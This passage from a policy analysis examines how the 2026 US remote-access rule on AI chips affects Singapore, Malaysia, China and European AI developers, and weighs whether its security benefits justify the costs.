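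American cloud companies still lose any Chinese tenants above the threshold. But SemiAnalysis's $12.58 billion figure doesn't measure American losses, because much of the delayed or cancelled business it counted presumably belonged to Asian operators.

### Singapore and Malaysia

Singapore responded within hours of the announcement. Its digital and trade ministries said they were talking to affected companies and exploring how to arrange "trusted access" for Singaporean ones, according to Garekar. The government said it didn't condone companies using their links to Singapore to get round other countries' laws (Ang, 2026, *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’*). Prime Minister Lawrence Wong then offered to help American officials check how companies use AI chips in Singapore (Tham, 2026, *S’pore can facilitate US checks on AI chip use*).

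Singapore's home affairs ministry, for its part, complained that the US Justice Department and the FBI had done little to help with its investigations into chip diversion, despite repeated requests. By 1 December, relations looked better in public. In AsiaOne's *Singapore can shape standard for trusted AI data centres* (2026), Jacob Helberg, the US Under Secretary of State for Economic Affairs, praised Singapore's cooperation.

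Malaysia began tightening its own controls before the American rule. Since July 2025, it has required permits for exports of American AI chips. On 12 November 2026, four days before BIS announced the rule, Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said the government was considering a law to monitor data centres and their use of powerful chips (AsiaOne's *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026)). American suspicions about chip diversion probably led to that proposal.

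After the announcement, Johari told data-centre operators to comply, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026) reports that he also sought clarification from Washington and began looking into alleged re-exports. On 24 November, the United States put Megaspeed and six related entities on its trade blacklist. Malaysia's trade ministry then had the investment agency tell operators not to host, lease space to or serve any of the seven.

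Both governments have strong reasons to cooperate. If BIS decided that they tolerated evasion, it could downgrade their status in the export-control system, which would affect trade in many other goods. The United States was also Malaysia's largest foreign investor in the first nine months of 2026, investing about 60 billion ringgit compared with China's 38 billion.

#### Data centres that may never open

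In those nine months, Malaysia approved 123.5 billion ringgit (about US$30 billion) of investment in data centres and cloud computing, 35.2 per cent of all the investment it approved, according to Mustaffa (2026), in *'Sudden chill amid a boom'*. The government counts 117 data-centre projects with a combined maximum demand of about 23,500 megawatts. Total peak electricity demand in Peninsular Malaysia was about 20,000 megawatts in 2024, so much of that data-centre capacity must still be unbuilt.

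A property consultant in Johor, the centre of the boom, told Mustaffa that investors hadn't fled but had become more selective. Projects that depend on Chinese customers, or have no clear way to comply with the rule, could struggle to raise money. A source in Shanghai who used to manage a Malaysian project said that up to half of the future capacity that operators in South-East Asia have signed for "may not happen".

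This is one unnamed person's guess, and his explanation suggests that the rule isn't the only reason. He said operators had reserved large amounts of electricity early to fix the price, and were prepared to pay a penalty if the demand never came. Some of this capacity was therefore speculative, and operators might have abandoned it even without the American rule.

Operators that don't serve China also face delays. Suppose a Malaysian company orders 2,000 H100s to rent to local hospitals and waits 90 days for a licence. At $2 per chip-hour, it loses about $8.6 million in rental income, minus the electricity it saves. Meanwhile, the hospitals may sign up with an American competitor that can open immediately.

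The rule could affect a data centre in the Brazilian state of Ceará, in which TikTok announced in December 2025 that it would invest more than 200 billion reais. TikTok's parent company, ByteDance, has its headquarters in Beijing. The exemption for recommender systems may cover the chips used to select TikTok's videos, but it doesn't appear to remove the separate licence requirement for shipments to Brazil.

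#### Will these countries turn to Chinese chips?

Singapore and Malaysia have so far mainly tried to keep their access to American chips, even though a government that can't rely on those chips has a reason to look for other suppliers. Malaysia's brief experience with Huawei helps explain why. In May 2025, days after BIS warned that using Huawei's Ascend chips could violate American export controls, a deputy minister announced an AI system in Malaysia that would run on them. She soon withdrew her remarks, and the trade ministry described the project as private.

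Huawei also has few chips to export, since it can't yet meet demand in China. The risk to the United States is greater later in the decade, when Huawei may have more to export and governments will remember how quickly Washington changed the rules.

Building a domestic chip industry is slower, and the November rule makes it harder. When a company orders an advanced chip, the factory must presume that the chip is a restricted data-centre chip unless the factory can show otherwise. BIS narrowed the ways to overcome this presumption for designers in countries where AI chips need a licence, which now include Singapore and Malaysia. Morrison Foerster notes that the change doesn't apply to designers that BIS has approved or authorised. Malaysia agreed in 2025 to pay the British company Arm $250 million over ten years for chip designs and training, so the change could soon affect Malaysian designers.

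### China's response

China condemned the remote-access rule the day after its announcement. Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026) reported that the foreign ministry complained that Washington was interfering in normal trade between China and other countries. The commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if the United States persisted, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026), but neither ministry specified any.

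China has acted on such threats before. In December 2024, the day after Washington tightened its chip controls, Beijing banned exports to the United States of gallium and germanium, two metals that chipmakers use. It suspended the ban in November 2025 during a trade truce. In August 2026, it tightened export controls on drones and their components, opened a security review of imported printers and copiers, and put six American entities on a countermeasures list. China Daily's *China hits back at US with countermeasures* (2026) describes these measures as a response to a series of American restrictions on Chinese companies. The measures came three months before the remote-access rule, so they can't count as a cost of that rule.

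China's limits on data exports predate the American data rule and aren't retaliation for it. Beijing relaxed them less than a month after President Biden signed the order behind the rule. But China's Data Security Law allows it to answer another country's discriminatory data restrictions in kind, which leaves American companies in China exposed to retaliation if the dispute worsens.

#### Spending on domestic chips

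China was paying to develop its own chip industry long before the United States restricted AI chips in October 2022. The government set up a national investment fund for chips with about 139 billion yuan in 2014 and a second with 204 billion in 2019. It added a third in May 2024 with 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion).

The American controls probably made the third fund larger, but they can't account for its full size. If it had exceeded the second fund by the same proportion as the second exceeded the first, it would have had about 300 billion yuan. This is only a rough estimate of what Beijing would have spent anyway, because two earlier funds are too few to establish a trend and the second came after American restrictions on the Chinese companies ZTE and Huawei.

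The decision by Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance to move part of their 2027 budgets to Chinese suppliers is much easier to link to the remote-access rule, because they made it within two weeks of the rule. Other costs come from Beijing's own ban on foreign AI chips in state-funded data centres, which forces those centres to use Chinese chips that often need more electricity for the same work. Chinese taxpayers are helping to pay for that extra electricity. The *Financial Times* reported in November 2025 that local governments were offering to cut power bills by up to half for large data centres that used domestic chips.

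### Have European rules held back European developers?

Critics of regulation often argue that a country that limits its own developers helps its rivals. Europe offers the best-documented cases of AI companies delaying products or giving up training data:

| Product or data | What happened in the EU | Rule involved |
|---|---|---|
| Google's Bard chatbot | Arrived in July 2023, nearly four months after the US and UK release | GDPR; the Irish regulator wanted more information on privacy risks |
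| Public posts on Facebook and Instagram | Meta paused its plan to train on them in June 2024 and began in May 2025 | GDPR; dispute over the legal basis for training |
| Public posts on X | X agreed in August 2024 to stop using some of them to train its Grok model | GDPR; same dispute |
| Apple Intelligence on iPhones | Arrived in spring 2025, about five months after the US release | Digital Markets Act, a competition law |

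None of these delays resulted from a transfer rule. The three GDPR cases concerned whether and how companies could use personal data, and the companies would have faced the same questions if they had kept everything in Europe. Apple blamed its delay on requirements to make its products work with competitors' products. Part of that delay may have had other causes, because Apple added support for several European languages at the same time.

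The cases are also weak evidence that Europe helped its rivals. All four companies are American, so the table shows Europeans waiting for foreign products, and Chinese developers face the same law when they offer services in Europe. The lost data may not have mattered much. Meta released its largest Llama 3.1 model in July 2024, a month after pausing its plans to train on European posts. The posts might have helped later models with European languages and local references, but Meta could evidently build a strong model without them.

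The critics have a better case in Meta's licence for Llama 4, a family of models released in April 2025. The licence bars companies based in the EU from using the family's multimodal models, which handle images as well as text. A start-up in Shenzhen could therefore build a product on a model that was off limits to one in Paris. When Meta first withheld such models in 2024, it cited Europe's "unpredictable" regulation. Meta chose to withhold them, and it had an interest in making European regulation look harmful, but the Paris start-up was still at a disadvantage. The start-up could use another open model, including a Chinese one, so the restriction may have encouraged Europeans to depend on Chinese technology.

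European law can also burden local developers more than foreign ones. The GDPR covers a French company's use of personal data wherever the people described live, including the names on an American web page. A developer in Shanghai with no European office or customers can generally train on the same page without following the GDPR. This difference supports the critics' argument, but it comes from the law's general scope, so repealing the transfer rules wouldn't remove it.

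Transfer rules apparently delayed Tesla's driver-assistance system in China, because Tesla couldn't count on permission to export its driving video. The delay gave Chinese carmakers more time to improve their own systems, so the rules helped developers in the country that imposed them.

### Are the costs worth paying?

Supporters of the American limits reply that the exemptions for American companies and recommender systems protect American industry from most of the cost. This is a good answer to the charge that the remote-access rule will cripple American AI. But the exemptions do little to help a Singaporean operator, which has to pay for ownership checks and wait for licences while its American competitors keep expanding.

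The Justice Department argues that the national-security benefits of its data rule far outweigh the cost, though it doesn't put a value on the benefits. It says adversaries who exploit such data could target well over 100 million Americans. The rule therefore costs less than $5 a year per potential target, which seems reasonable if it prevents even a few serious espionage cases. But companies may have to pay for compliance even when a rival can get the same records from a foreign broker.

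The case for limiting access to compute depends on how valuable it is to delay Chinese developers. Even if a delay of a few months is valuable, maintaining it has a cost every year, because Chinese developers would start to catch up once they could buy or rent enough chips. That cost may also rise as Chinese chips improve and foreign customers have more alternatives.

The Institute for Security and Technology lists credibility among the things the United States must weigh against security. BIS says it wants the world to adopt American technology, yet it has made that technology harder to buy in five countries that were eager customers. A standard for trusted data centres, of the kind Helberg discussed in connection with Singapore, could ease this conflict if BIS let operators that met it buy chips without a separate licence for each shipment. Operators would still have to turn away large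 Chinese customers or get a licence to serve them, but a company that rents only to local hospitals would no longer be burdened by a restriction aimed at Chinese customers.
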